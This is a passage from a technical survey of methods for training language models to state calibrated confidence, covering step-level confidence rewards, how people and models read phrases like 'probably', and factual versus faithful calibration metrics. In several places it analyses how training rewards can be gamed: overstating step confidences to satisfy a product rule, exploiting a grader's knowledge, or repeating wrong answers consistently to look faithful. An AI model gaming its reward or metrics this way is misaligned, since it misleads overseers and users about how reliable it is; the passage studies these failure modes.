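
When a model states its confidence, it no longer needs to know the threshold, because anyone can apply one afterwards. To train confidences for steps, Wu and colleagues have the model reason privately, then write out its solution with a confidence and a short explanation of any doubt for each step. They combine these confidences into one for the whole solution, and tried both multiplying them and taking the lowest. They reward the combined confidence with 2qv − q², the form of the Brier score they use for whole answers.

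Multiplying the steps' confidences is valid if the steps succeed or fail independently and the answer is right only when every step is. A wrong ten-step solution with a confidence of 0.8 for every step has a product of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11, which is a reasonable confidence for a wrong answer. The penalty is only 0.11² = 0.012, so the reward barely discourages the ten step confidences, which may all be much too high.

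Mistakes also tend to occur together, which makes the problem worse. Suppose a solution has two steps that are always right or wrong together, each with a 0.6 chance of being right. The solution then has a 0.6 chance of being right, but the honest confidences multiply to 0.36. To bring the product up to 0.6, the model has to state about 0.77 for each step. Because the reward is proper for the solution as a whole, it makes the model overstate its confidence in the steps.

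Taking the lowest confidence avoids this, since the lowest of 0.6 and 0.6 is 0.6. In the ten-step example, the whole solution gets a confidence of 0.11 only if the model gives at least one step that confidence, which encourages it to look for the weakest step. But the rule distorts the stated confidences when errors are independent. If a biography counts as right only when all three of its claims are true, the Ödmark biography has a 0.108 chance of being right. The model would have to state 0.108 for the medal, although that claim's true chance is 0.2, and it could state anything higher for the other two claims.

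Neither rule can identify which claim in a single answer is wrong. Under multiplication, confidences of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 earn the same reward as 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, even though the second set gives the birthplace the lowest confidence and the medal the highest. The model can learn which claims should get low confidence only across many problems, from the kinds of steps that keep appearing in failed solutions.

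The main test is BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems. The first results are for confidence in the whole answer. All the trained models started from Qwen3 4B, while GPT-5 received only a prompt. The ECE is a smoothed version that doesn't sort answers into groups.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.599 | 0.715 |
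| Trained on correctness alone | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.518 | 0.786 |
| One confidence per answer | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.161 | 0.902 |
| Confidence per step, multiplied | 38.5% | 0.166 | 0.166 | 0.883 |
| Confidence per step, lowest | 38.4% | 0.220 | 0.194 | 0.863 |
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.208 | 0.706 |

Training on correctness alone left the model badly overconfident, and each of the confidence rewards corrected most of this overconfidence without lowering accuracy. The small models were much better than GPT-5 at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, although they had been trained on mathematics with this kind of reward and GPT-5 had not. The small models' ECE was no better than GPT-5's.

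Wu and colleagues emphasise another measure, the "SNR gain", on which the small model with multiplied step confidences scores 0.806 and GPT-5 only 0.207. It compares the ratio of right to wrong answers, averaged over all thresholds, with the ratio when the model answers everything. A model that states confidence q answers at a share q of the thresholds, so the gain equals the logarithm of the ratio between its average confidence in right answers and its average confidence in wrong ones. With natural logarithms, that ratio is about 2.2 for the small model and 1.2 for GPT-5. The measure tends to favour weaker models, because the same difference in confidence between right and wrong answers makes a larger ratio when confidences are low throughout.

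GPT-5 judged the individual steps and could see the correct final answer. The last column gives the Brier score of a forecaster that always states the share of correct steps as its confidence.

| Model | Steps correct | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Constant forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B before training | 55.8% | 0.456 | 0.617 | 0.419 | 0.247 |
| Step confidences, multiplied | 49.7% | 0.311 | 0.741 | 0.305 | 0.250 |
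| Step confidences, lowest | 53.7% | 0.258 | 0.788 | 0.251 | 0.249 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.1% | 0.130 | 0.719 | 0.104 | 0.097 |

The model learned something about its steps from labels for the final answer alone. Its AUROC rose from 0.617 to 0.788 under the lowest-confidence rule. This rule beat multiplication on every measure, as the analysis of correlated errors would suggest. But even the better of the two trained models only matches a constant forecaster on the Brier score. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a much lower ECE, mainly because most of its steps are correct. Its accuracy hardly varied with its stated confidence.

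PPO provides another measure of confidence that the model doesn't have to state, because it trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward an answer will get. For whole answers on BeyondAIME, the critic had the lowest ECE of all, 0.061. It wasn't useful for scoring individual steps, because it predicts whether the whole solution will succeed. Its value fell when the model identified a contradiction, not at the earlier step that contained the mistake.

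Wu and colleagues also tested whether the skill carries over from mathematics to facts. They tested the model that states one confidence per answer on SimpleQA, without further training. Its AUROC was 0.704, up from 0.561 for the original Qwen3, and its ECE fell from 0.821 to 0.459. They call this ECE comparable to that of much larger models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.451). But only 5.8% of the small model's answers were right, so always stating a confidence of 0 would have given it an ECE of 0.058. Some ability to rank answers transferred, but the confidences remained far too high. The test does not show whether confidence in individual steps would transfer to the claims in a biography.

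### What the labels cost and what they miss

| Method | What gets a confidence | Labels for training | What the reward can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoVeC | Each sentence | An accuracy rating for every sentence | Which claim in a sentence is wrong |
| CURE | Each claim in a list | A verdict on every claim, and a larger model to correct confidences | The prose written from the list |
| Step confidences | Each step of a solution | The correct final answer | Whether any particular step is right |

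Final-answer labels take the least work to collect, but they give the least precise confidences. If a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, the step-based reward treats every step as sound. A biography has no final answer to check. Labeling it by whether all its claims are true would require checking each one, and then it makes more sense to use the separate labels. Learning from the final answer alone is therefore mainly useful for problems where many steps lead to one result.

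CURE has the most precise labels, but its reward covers only the list of claims. If the model turns "possibly born in Uppsala" into a flat statement when it writes the final prose, training doesn't penalise it. LoVeC avoids this problem because the tagged sentences are the final answer.

Other recent papers use the same general design with different labels. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) applies the log score to confidences in medical reports, either for each sentence or for the whole report. The aim is to improve the confidences without changing the quality of the reports. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains a model's confidence in each sentence to match how consistently the model repeats that sentence across samples, so this part of the reward doesn't need a fact-checker.

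Claims can also be calibrated without training the model. Abbasli, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, split a finished answer into claims and scored each one by the model's own assessment, by how often it recurred in other answers, or by a mix of the two. They then fitted a simple curve on labelled examples to turn the scores into probabilities. For GPT-4o on TriviaQA, this gave an ECE of 0.006. Rescaling can correct the level of the confidences but can't improve their order, and the AUROC was only 0.623. The Brier score of 0.208 was also worse than the 0.163 from a simpler method that scores whole answers by their word probabilities.

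The approach failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions, where GPT-4o's ECE was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for a rescaled score for the whole answer. Abbasli and colleagues found that the model stated false claims fluently and rated them highly when asked. Another method, in which a second model cross-examines the first to find contradictions, lowered the ECE to 0.112.

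## What probability does "probably" stand for?

Most methods that score claims directly have the model write a number next to each one. Suppose the biography instead says that Karin Ödmark "probably" took her doctorate in 1924. Someone has to decide what number "probably" stands for before that sentence can be scored. If the claim has a 0.6 chance of being true, reading the word as 0.9 makes the expected Brier score 0.09 worse than reading it as 0.6.

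### How people read the words

Psychologists have asked people to put numbers on words like "probably" since at least the 1960s. The simplest method is to ask for one percentage, but a vague word fits a range of probabilities, some better than others. *Measuring the Vague Meanings of Probability Terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) therefore describes each phrase by a curve, called its membership function. The curve is 0 for probabilities that the phrase can't describe, 1 for those it definitely describes, and in between for borderline cases. One person's curve for "probably" might rise from 0 at a probability of 0.5 to 1 at 0.7, then fall as the probability approaches 0.95.

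Wallsten and colleagues estimated these curves in two experiments by having people compare probabilities in pairs. The curves differed a good deal between people, but each person's own curves were stable. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987) found the same pattern in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*. Carelessness therefore doesn't fully explain the disagreement, and asking the same people again won't remove it.

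In *The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities*, Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues (2022) combined 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and calculated the average probability assigned to each of 35 phrases. The averages run from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50% and "reasonably possible" at 62%. Vogel and colleagues conclude that the studies show a consensus about what the phrases mean.

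That conclusion fits the averages better than individual readers. Results differed significantly between studies for 29 of the 35 phrases, and in one earlier experiment that Vogel and colleagues cite, people's values for "likely" ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. The small standard error for "perhaps", 3.6 points, measures uncertainty in the average, not how much readers differ. About half the studies used students, and only one asked patients.

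People agree more about the order of probability phrases than about the numbers they stand for. Vogel and colleagues mention a comparison in which British, Greek and Malaysian participants ranked 23 phrases in much the same order but gave them quite different values. A few phrases may be safe enough to use as they are, because *Verbal Probability Terms for Communicating Clinical Risk*, a review of medical studies, found five that laypeople and health workers read consistently.

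How people read a phrase also depends on what it describes. *Lost in Translation?* cites experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when it described a severe outcome than when it described a neutral one. The review *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* reports that in health studies, average readings of "rare" ranged from 7% to 21%, and of "common" from 34% to 71%.

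One remedy is to publish a table that defines each phrase as a range of probabilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), for example, defines "very likely" as above 90%. Budescu (2016) describes an experiment in which he and three colleagues asked people to read IPCC statements. One group could consult the IPCC's table, while the other saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". More than 10,000 people in 24 countries took part, according to the journalists Verma, Howgego and Padma. FERN's news item *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that 27% of people read the phrases as the IPCC uses them, compared with 40% when they saw the numbers. In most errors, people read high probabilities as too low and low ones as too high.

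Official tables also differ from each other. The IPCC uses "very unlikely" to mean less than 10%, while ICD 203, the directive that sets the scale for US intelligence agencies, uses it to mean 5% to 20%. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 scale on 924 people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, note that participants' interpretations in that test matched the official ranges less often for negative phrases such as "unlikely".

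Negative phrases also suggest things a number doesn't capture. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues report eight experiments with 4,150 participants. Participants thought scientists agreed less about an outcome described as "unlikely" than about one described as having "a small probability". A scoring rule that converts both phrases to 0.2 ignores this difference.

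Numbers cause problems too, though smaller ones. *Words or numbers?* pooled ten studies of how people interpret information about the side effects of medicines. Those who saw the word "common" estimated the risk to be about 35 percentage points higher than those who saw a figure. But even among people who saw a figure, only 9% to 50%, depending on the study, gave the right probability afterwards.

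### How language models read them

A language model that translates these phrases into probabilities may assign different values than people would. Petridis and colleagues gave 11 phrases to 19 models, ten times each, and compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people, and their values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" agreed with people's. Their values for the other phrases were higher. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

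The 37 for "possible" is a poor target, because people tend to read the word as either close to zero or close to 50. The human figures are also old, and usage may have changed since. The models seemed to overrate negative phrases by about 2 points more than positive ones, but that difference could be chance.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model was self-consistent. They gave it a number, asked for a phrase that matched, and then asked separately what number the phrase stood for. The two numbers differed by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 27.7 for Llama 3 8B. Always answering 50 would give an average difference of 25 points. Mistral 7B did no better than chance. Asking models to explain their readings made most models' readings steadier but didn't bring them closer to people's. GPT-5.4-nano sometimes reversed the scale while explaining and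 gave "impossible" a value of 90.

Models also have trouble going from numbers to words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) gave nine models sets of simulated predictions and had them choose one of seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually chose the same phrase for the same predictions, but they didn't reliably choose stronger phrases for higher probabilities. Their choices also varied with the setting, such as cancer or restaurant recommendations. Telling the models the most likely probability reduced the effect of the setting but didn't fix the miscalibration. The study's calibration score also deducts points for phrases a model never uses, so a model that used only four phrases would lose points even if it always chose stronger phrases for higher probabilities.

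A more serious problem is that a grader's own knowledge can affect how it reads a hedge. Petridis and colleagues describe work by Belem and others in which models gave the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement it was attached to. People did this too, but much less. Suppose a grader normally reads "possibly" as 0.5, but as 0.6 on claims it knows to be true and 0.4 on claims it knows to be false. Every claim hedged with "possibly" then gets a Brier score of 0.16, whether it is true or false. An honest 0.6 for Ödmark's doctorate has a worse expected score, 0.24. The policy would get credit for the grader's knowledge. Hiding the claim from the grader, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues did with their placeholder, prevents this.

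### Tables, mappers and distributions

The simplest way to turn a hedge into a number is to look it up in a fixed table. Eikema and colleagues built one from the averages in Vogel and colleagues and used it to train models to match their hedges to how consistently they repeat an answer. In this table, "possible" covers confidences from 0.4 to 0.55, "likely" from 0.55 to 0.7, "very likely" from 0.8 to 0.9, and "certain" everything above 0.9. Anyone can check a table, and it gives the same result every time. But it has no entry for a hedge like "I'm fairly sure, though I may be confusing her with her sister", and a reader used to the IPCC's scale would take "very likely" to mean a higher probability than this table assigns it.

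Tao and colleagues trained a small model, a mapper, to estimate how much confidence a whole sentence expresses. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 200 questions with varying degrees of confidence, then sampled 10,000 sentences from the answers and collected five human ratings of each, from 0 to 100. On test sentences, the mapper had a root mean squared error of about 7 points, compared with about 14 for GPT-5 with a direct prompt. The mapper is also fast enough to use during training. It scored a full set of test answers in about a second, while GPT-5 took over ten minutes.

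The 7 points understate how far the mapper is from a typical reader, because Tao and colleagues discarded ratings more than one standard deviation from the average for each level of confidence. That left 12,762 of the 50,000 ratings. Many of the discarded ratings came from people who hadn't followed the instructions, but others came from careful people with unusual readings. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30% and 70% would both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple", and suggest predicting a distribution instead of an average. The test set also has few sentences at the extremes. Only 64 of its 1,622 sentences express high confidence, where the log score is most sensitive to errors.

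In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) represent each hedge by a Beta distribution, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The mean, α/(α + β), is the average reading of the hedge, and the sum α + β is higher when readers agree more. To build a lexicon, they collected hedges from three large models and had another model insert each hedge into statements that nobody can verify, so that a rater's knowledge would not affect its reading. They then had three small models rate every sentence three times and fitted a Beta distribution to the ratings for each hedge.

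They use the lexicon to rewrite answers. First they estimate the confidence in an answer and correct its mean using labelled examples. Then they find the 30 hedges whose means are closest to the corrected mean, keep the five whose whole distributions are closest, and give these to a model that rewrites the answer. When the confidence came from agreement between 20 sampled answers, rewriting lowered the calibration error by 45% to 59% on three question sets. A model given only the target distribution, without the lexicon, preserved the content equally well, but its wording matched the target less closely.

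The same three small models, Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, built the lexicon and judged the rewritten answers, so the test favours the lexicon. Close relatives of the Llama and Mistral models did worst on consistency in the study by Petridis and colleagues. Averaging nine ratings should help, and Yeh and colleagues also checked the ensemble against the human ratings from Tao and colleagues. But those ratings kept little of the original disagreement between raters, so they can't show whether the lexicon's spreads match the spread among people.

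### What ambiguity costs

The spread matters because ambiguity worsens the score even when the average reader is right. Let Q be the probability that a randomly chosen reader takes from a phrase, with mean m and variance s² across readers. A reader who takes it as q has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². Averaging (q − p)² over readers gives (m − p)² + s², so

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (m − p)² + s²

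The first term is the uncertainty in the claim itself. The second measures how far the average reading is from the true chance, and the third measures how much readings differ between readers. The formula assumes that readers don't already know whether the claim is true. If they give the phrase a higher probability when the claim is true, as in the "possibly" example, the score improves by twice the covariance between reading and truth.

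For "probably", take m = 0.7 and s = 0.15, round numbers that fit the range of 0.5 to 0.95 for "likely". The scores for claims with different chances of being true are:

| True chance | p(1 − p) | (m − p)² | s² | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.0225 | 0.1525 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.2325 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.0225 | 0.2725 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0225 | 0.4325 |

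Even when a claim has exactly a 0.7 chance of being true, the penalty for writing "probably" is 0.0225 higher than for writing "70%", if everyone reads the percentage literally. Stating a number that is wrong by 0.15 adds the same penalty.

A mapper that outputs only the average reading omits the loss from readers interpreting a phrase differently. It grades "probably" as 0.7, so "probably" and "70%" earn the same reward, and training doesn't favor the clearer one. A lexicon that gives each phrase a Beta distribution can include this loss, because the distribution's variance is m(1 − m)/(α + β + 1), where m is the mean. In the table, "probably" has α = 5.8 and β = 2.5. A policy trained with the full formula would probably move towards percentages, or towards the few phrases that people agree on.

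Yeh and colleagues treat disagreement among readers differently. Their Faithfulness Divergence is how far a reader's belief has to shift on learning the truth, multiplied by how strongly readers agree (α + β). A false claim that everyone reads as confident therefore scores worse than one that readers interpret differently. They propose the measure for evaluating answers, but it would make a poor reward because it approaches zero as α + β does, whether the claim is true or false. The best-scoring phrase would then be one that some readers take as certainly true and others as certainly false. With an even split, the formula above gives such a phrase an expected Brier score of 0.5, the same as a random guess stated with complete confidence.

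### Choosing from a few words

Suppose everyone agreed on four phrases, with "unlikely" meaning 0.2, "possibly" 0.4, "probably" 0.7 and "almost certainly" 0.95. The model could then no longer state 0.6 for the doctorate. The extra Brier penalty for a phrase is the squared distance between its value and p, so the best phrase is the nearest one. For Ödmark, the best phrases are "almost certainly" for the birthplace, "probably" for the doctorate and "unlikely" for the medal, with extra penalties of 0.0025, 0.01 and 0.

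The phrase with the nearest probability doesn't always get the best expected log score. If a claim has a 0.84 chance of being true, 0.95 is closer than 0.7, but "probably" (0.7) gets the better expected score, −0.49 against −0.52. The log score's heavier penalty for confident mistakes moves the boundary between the two phrases from the midpoint, 0.825, to about 0.854.

A small vocabulary of probability phrases loses little accuracy. Seven phrases that divide the scale evenly would worsen the expected Brier score by at most 0.005, and by 0.0017 on average if all chances are equally common. Disagreement about what "probably" means worsens it by about 13 times that average. This disagreement can also make another phrase the better choice, even when that phrase's usual meaning is further from the claim's actual chance. For a claim with a 0.62 chance of being true, "probably" worsens the score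 by 0.0289 once the spread in readers' interpretations is included. "About even" worsens it by 0.0169 if readers take it as 0.5 with a spread of only 0.05.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, train models to choose from a fixed set of confidences. The model answers a question and then writes a confidence from 0 to 100. The method looks at the probability qᵢ that the model gives to each number i it could have written, and scores them all at once with the tokenised Brier score:

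Σ qᵢ (v − i/100)²

where v is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the average Brier score over all the numbers that the model might have written. Li and colleagues prove that the expected score is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number nearest to the true chance. The reason is that the score is a weighted average of the cost of each number, and a weighted average is lowest when all the weight is on the cheapest one.

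This expected score has the same form as the penalty for ambiguity, but m and s² are now the mean and variance of the model's own number. If a model writes 40% half the time and 80% the other half for a claim with a 0.6 chance of being true, it is right on average, but its inconsistency adds 0.04 to the expected penalty.

Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. On new questions from that set, its ECE fell from 0.480 to 0.041. On TriviaQA it fell from 0.190 to 0.039, but on StrategyQA it fell only from 0.147 to 0.139. Qwen2.5 7B improved less, with its average ECE over five question sets falling from 0.378 to 0.287. All these tests use one confidence per answer, not one per claim.

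The trained models could also answer with "high", "medium" or "low". Li and colleagues report only the AUROC for these answers, because the three words have no defined probabilities. The models beat the other methods at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but AUROC doesn't measure whether "high" corresponds to 0.8 or 0.95. Training on words would require replacing i/100 with a value for each word, and the theorem would then hold only for those values.

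### Whose usage does the model learn?

Suppose the grader treats "possible" as 0.51, the average reading from the 19 models that Petridis and colleagues tested. The policy learns to write "possible" for claims with about an even chance of being true, and the grader scores it as well calibrated. People who read the word as 0.37 will trust these claims too little, which adds (0.51 − 0.37)² ≈ 0.02 to their own Brier score, but the reward will not reflect this difference.

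A proper reward doesn't by itself push the policy towards phrases that people misread. If a mapper assigns 0.6 to ten phrases, all ten earn the same reward. But other parts of training can favor some of these phrases over others. Reward models tend to score hedges lower, so a policy trained on both rewards would earn more by using phrases that sound more confident to raters than the mapper's probability implies.

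Existing tests mostly use the same translation of hedges into probabilities for training and grading, or closely related ones. Eikema and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the trained models' hedges using the table that produced the training data. GPT-5's judgements correlated at 0.92 with the researchers' own labels for 100 answers, but those labels followed the same table. This shows that GPT-5 can apply the table, but it doesn't show that readers understand the hedges that way.

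Tao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on hedged sentences from the same four large models that supplied the mapper's examples, then used the mapper to grade it. The ECE fell from 0.440 to 0.284 on NQ-Open, but only from 0.778 to 0.755 on SimpleQA. Band and colleagues' test with human readers comes closest to an independent test, but many of the paragraphs used percentages and the readers had passed a screening. A stronger test would use one mapper to train a policy to hedge in words, then measure its answers with other mappers and unscreened readers.

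More evidence about how people act on hedges suggests that one mapper won't work for every language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou prompted GPT-4o to answer test questions in five languages and express its confidence. Weak expressions such as "I think" made up 59% of the expressions in Japanese but about 4% in English. Strong ones made up 80% in Mandarin and 42% in English. Even with only three categories (weak, moderate and strong), the people who sorted the expressions agreed only moderately, and least in Mandarin.

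The study's reliance test used bilingual participants, who were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than on its English counterpart, presumably because Japanese speakers hedge so often that a hedge signals less doubt. A mapper trained on English ratings would therefore overestimate the caution in a Japanese hedge. The study also cites earlier work in which people relied on plain answers even more than on strongly worded ones, which supports grading an unhedged claim as if it came with a stated confidence close to 1.

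## Should confidence be scored against the facts or against the model's own belief?

Once a hedge has a number, most of the training methods above set the reward by comparing that number with the truth of the claim, which is called factual calibration. Others compare it with how sure the model is, which is called faithful calibration. Researchers can't directly measure how sure a model is, so they usually ask it the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. "Belief" here means that level of agreement.

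The two targets often give similar numbers, because a model's guesses tend to vary from one answer to the next. They differ when a model keeps repeating the same falsehood. Suppose a model trained on an unreliable web page claims in 20 out of 20 answers that Karin Ödmark won a national medal. Its belief is 1, so stating the medal as plain fact is perfectly faithful. But if only 20% of claims like this are true, the plain statement has an expected Brier score of 0.8, while a stated confidence of 0.2 would score 0.16. Faithful confidence doesn't mislead the reader as long as the model's beliefs are accurate.

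### Measuring faithfulness

The standard measure comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* They use a judge model to rate the "decisiveness" of each claim, meaning the probability a reader would give it from the wording alone. They then sample 20 more answers and take the share that don't contradict the claim as the model's confidence in it. The faithfulness of an answer is

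1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence|

over its claims. If a model states without a hedge that Ödmark took her doctorate in 1924, and 8 of the 20 other answers give a different year, the faithfulness is 1 − |1 − 0.6| = 0.6. An absolute difference encourages exaggeration when the outcome is 0 or 1, but here the target is itself a fraction, so the best statement is that fraction.

Yona and colleagues measure a model's confidence in an answer by counting how many of its sampled answers contradict it, rather than how many match it, so that "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" don't count against each other. Vague answers and refusals don't lower the measured confidence either. "In the 1920s" contradicts neither 1924 nor 1925, and the judge is instructed to treat an answer that avoids the question as no contradiction. If a model says 1924 five times and declines to answer 15 times, its measured confidence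 in 1924 is 1. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) instead groups answers with the same meaning and defines confidence as the share in the largest group. Both measures depend on the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much answers vary. Near zero, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so its measured confidence is close to 1 whether or not it has learned the fact.

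Averaging faithfulness over all questions would favour models that are usually sure, because a model that never hedges gets a score equal to its average confidence. Yona and colleagues therefore sort answers into ten groups by confidence and give each group equal weight. On this measure, called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), a model that never hedges scores 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, five models from Google and OpenAI never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Prompts that asked for hedges raised the best score to 0.70, which Gemini Ultra achieved on PopQA.

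A model whose wording ignores its confidence can have a cMFG of 0.75, although Yona and colleagues, and later papers, treat 0.5 as the score of such a model. If it states 0.5 for every claim, it is off by only 0.25 on average across the ten groups. The resulting 0.75 is higher than the score of any model and prompt in Yona and colleagues' experiment. A cMFG slightly above 0.75 is therefore weak evidence that a model's hedges follow its beliefs, and it helps to check directly whether decisiveness rises with confidence. Yona and colleagues did this for two of their best results and found only a weak correlation.

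### Hedging a model's own answers

Eikema and colleagues' method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, trains a model on its own answers with hedges added. They asked three open models 5,654 PopQA questions, ten times each. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that didn't contradict it and looked up a matching hedge in a table of phrases. A second model worked the hedge into the answer, and they fine-tuned the original model on the results.

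If six of ten answers date Ödmark's doctorate to 1924, three to 1925 and one to 1926, each 1924 answer matches five of the other nine, or 56%, and gets the hedge "likely". The 1925 answers get "unlikely", and the 1926 answer gets "impossible". All ten go into the training data, so the model should keep giving each year as often as before and change only the wording.

Fine-tuning raised the cMFG of OLMo 2 13B, an open model, from 0.52 to 0.78 on PopQA. The fine-tuned model scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two question sets it hadn't trained on. All three scores are only slightly above the constant forecaster's 0.75, and accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.3 percentage points. A version that predicts a number instead of writing a hedge did best on PopQA, at 0.81, even though it never predicted a confidence above 0.8. It put 98% of its predictions between 0.1 and 0.7. Eikema and colleagues suggest that numbers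 score better because they don't need a judge to interpret them. It may also have helped that cMFG penalizes middling values only lightly.

Hedges can match the model's own confidence and still be of little use. On PopQA, the fine-tuned model called 34% of its own answers "impossible" and another 20% "almost impossible". Someone who asks when Ödmark took her doctorate and reads "It is impossible that she took her doctorate in 1926" will take it as a denial and still won't know the year.

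### Rewarding the match between confidence and belief

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* uses GRPO. The model writes 32 answers to each question, with a confidence between 0 and 1 after every sentence. A judge model checks each sentence against other sampled answers to estimate the model's belief g. For stated confidence c, the faithfulness reward is the average over sentences of

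1 − (c − g)²

Scoring against the model's belief uses the Brier score with belief in place of truth, and it gives a much less noisy signal. If a claim has a 0.6 chance of being true, its label is either 1 or 0, so the label differs from 0.6 by at least 0.4. If the model repeats a claim 60% of the time, an estimate from 20 samples will typically be within about 0.11 of 0.6.

The full reward gives faithfulness a weight of 12. It gives a weight of 1 each to a Brier term, which compares the average stated confidence with whether the answer is right, and to a bonus for right answers. The rest rewards correct formatting. The method therefore needs a checker to tell whether answers are right, although truth has little influence on the stated confidence. For a one-sentence answer with chance p of being right, the best confidence to state is (12g + p) ÷ 13, where g is the model's belief. For the medal,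 with a belief of 1 and a chance of 0.2, that is 0.94.

The "metacognitive feedback" is a second judgement by the model, this time of its own performance. After each answer, a prompt asks the model how well its stated confidences match its actual confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training compares this prediction, F, with the share S of sentences whose stated confidence is within 0.1 of the estimated belief:

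Z = 1 − (F − S)²

GRPO compares each answer's reward with its group's average. If an answer is more faithful than average, the method multiplies the faithfulness part of that difference by 1 + Z. When every sentence is within 0.1 of the estimate, a prediction of 0.8 gives a multiplier of 1.96, and a prediction of 0.2 gives 1.36. The 2,000 training questions are the 1,000 where the model rated its own faithfulness highest and the 1,000 where it rated it lowest.

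The table gives averages over ten test sets. The first number is cMFG*, a variant of cMFG that covers only the range of beliefs the model has. The second is accuracy, and the third is the Brier score, which here compares the model's beliefs, not its stated confidences, with the truth.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 31%, 0.33 | 0.54, 55%, 0.31 |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66, 31%, 0.29 | 0.67, 38%, 0.41 |
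| GRPO without the feedback | 0.77, 40%, 0.20 | 0.51, 59%, 0.26 |
| GRPO with the feedback | 0.84, 41%, 0.26 | 0.83, 57%, 0.19 |

With a prompt designed to improve faithfulness, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70. A forecaster that always states the middle of a model's range would score at least 0.75, so 0.84 is a clearer success than the earlier results. On PopQA, the trained models were also about equally faithful at every level of belief, which is impossible for a forecaster that always states the same confidence.

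It is less clear that self-judgement caused the improvement. The feedback largely prevented the malformed text that GRPO often produced without it, so some of the gain may come from more stable training. For Llama, the feedback also worsened the match between belief and truth from 0.20 to 0.26 (lower is better). Always forecasting 0.41, the model's accuracy, would score better, at 0.24.

### Passing either test without learning anything

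A forecaster that always gives the same probability can be factually calibrated, though a proper scoring rule penalises it. The equivalent for faithfulness is a model that gives the same answer every time and never hedges. This model is perfectly faithful, and a score based on belief does not penalise it.

The original cMFG happens to offer some protection, because a model like this has no answers in the low-confidence groups. If its beliefs are spread between 0.9 and 1 and each empty group counts as 0.5, it scores about 0.55. cMFG* loses this protection because it leaves out the empty part of the range, and the same model scores 0.95.

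The faithfulness reward doesn't directly favour agreement, since a belief of 0.6 stated as 0.6 gets the same reward as a belief of 1 stated as 1. But the second is easier to learn because the model doesn't have to identify which of its answers vary. Training could therefore still increase agreement, with effects like those seen under rewards that directly favour agreement or confidence. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared five such rewards on a small model and found that training eventually collapses with all of them, however carefully researchers tune the settings. In *From the Inside Out* (2026), the share of samples giving the majority answer rose during training, and a penalty that encourages diversity slowed the rise.

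Eikema and colleagues tested whether Faithful Uncertainty Tuning got its gains by making the answers more uniform. They sampled 20 answers per question before and after fine-tuning, grouped them by meaning, and computed the total variation distance between the two sets, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in each group's share. The distance was close to that between two batches from the original model, so the gains didn't come from more uniform answers.

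The reinforcement learning method is more exposed, because the model changes its own target as it trains. The trained models scored 0.82 and 0.81 on the original cMFG. If empty groups count as 0.5, those scores require answers in more than six of the ten groups on average, so the models hadn't started giving the same answer every time to each question, though their samples may still have agreed somewhat more often than before. In a simpler run, without the feedback or the specially chosen questions, Llama's accuracy rose from 31% to 39% while the Brier score of its beliefs worsened from 0.33 to 0.51. If its samples had always agreed, the score would have been 0.61. The most likely explanation is that the model had started to repeat its wrong answers more consistently, although the Brier score alone isn't enough to confirm that.

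### What each target is good for

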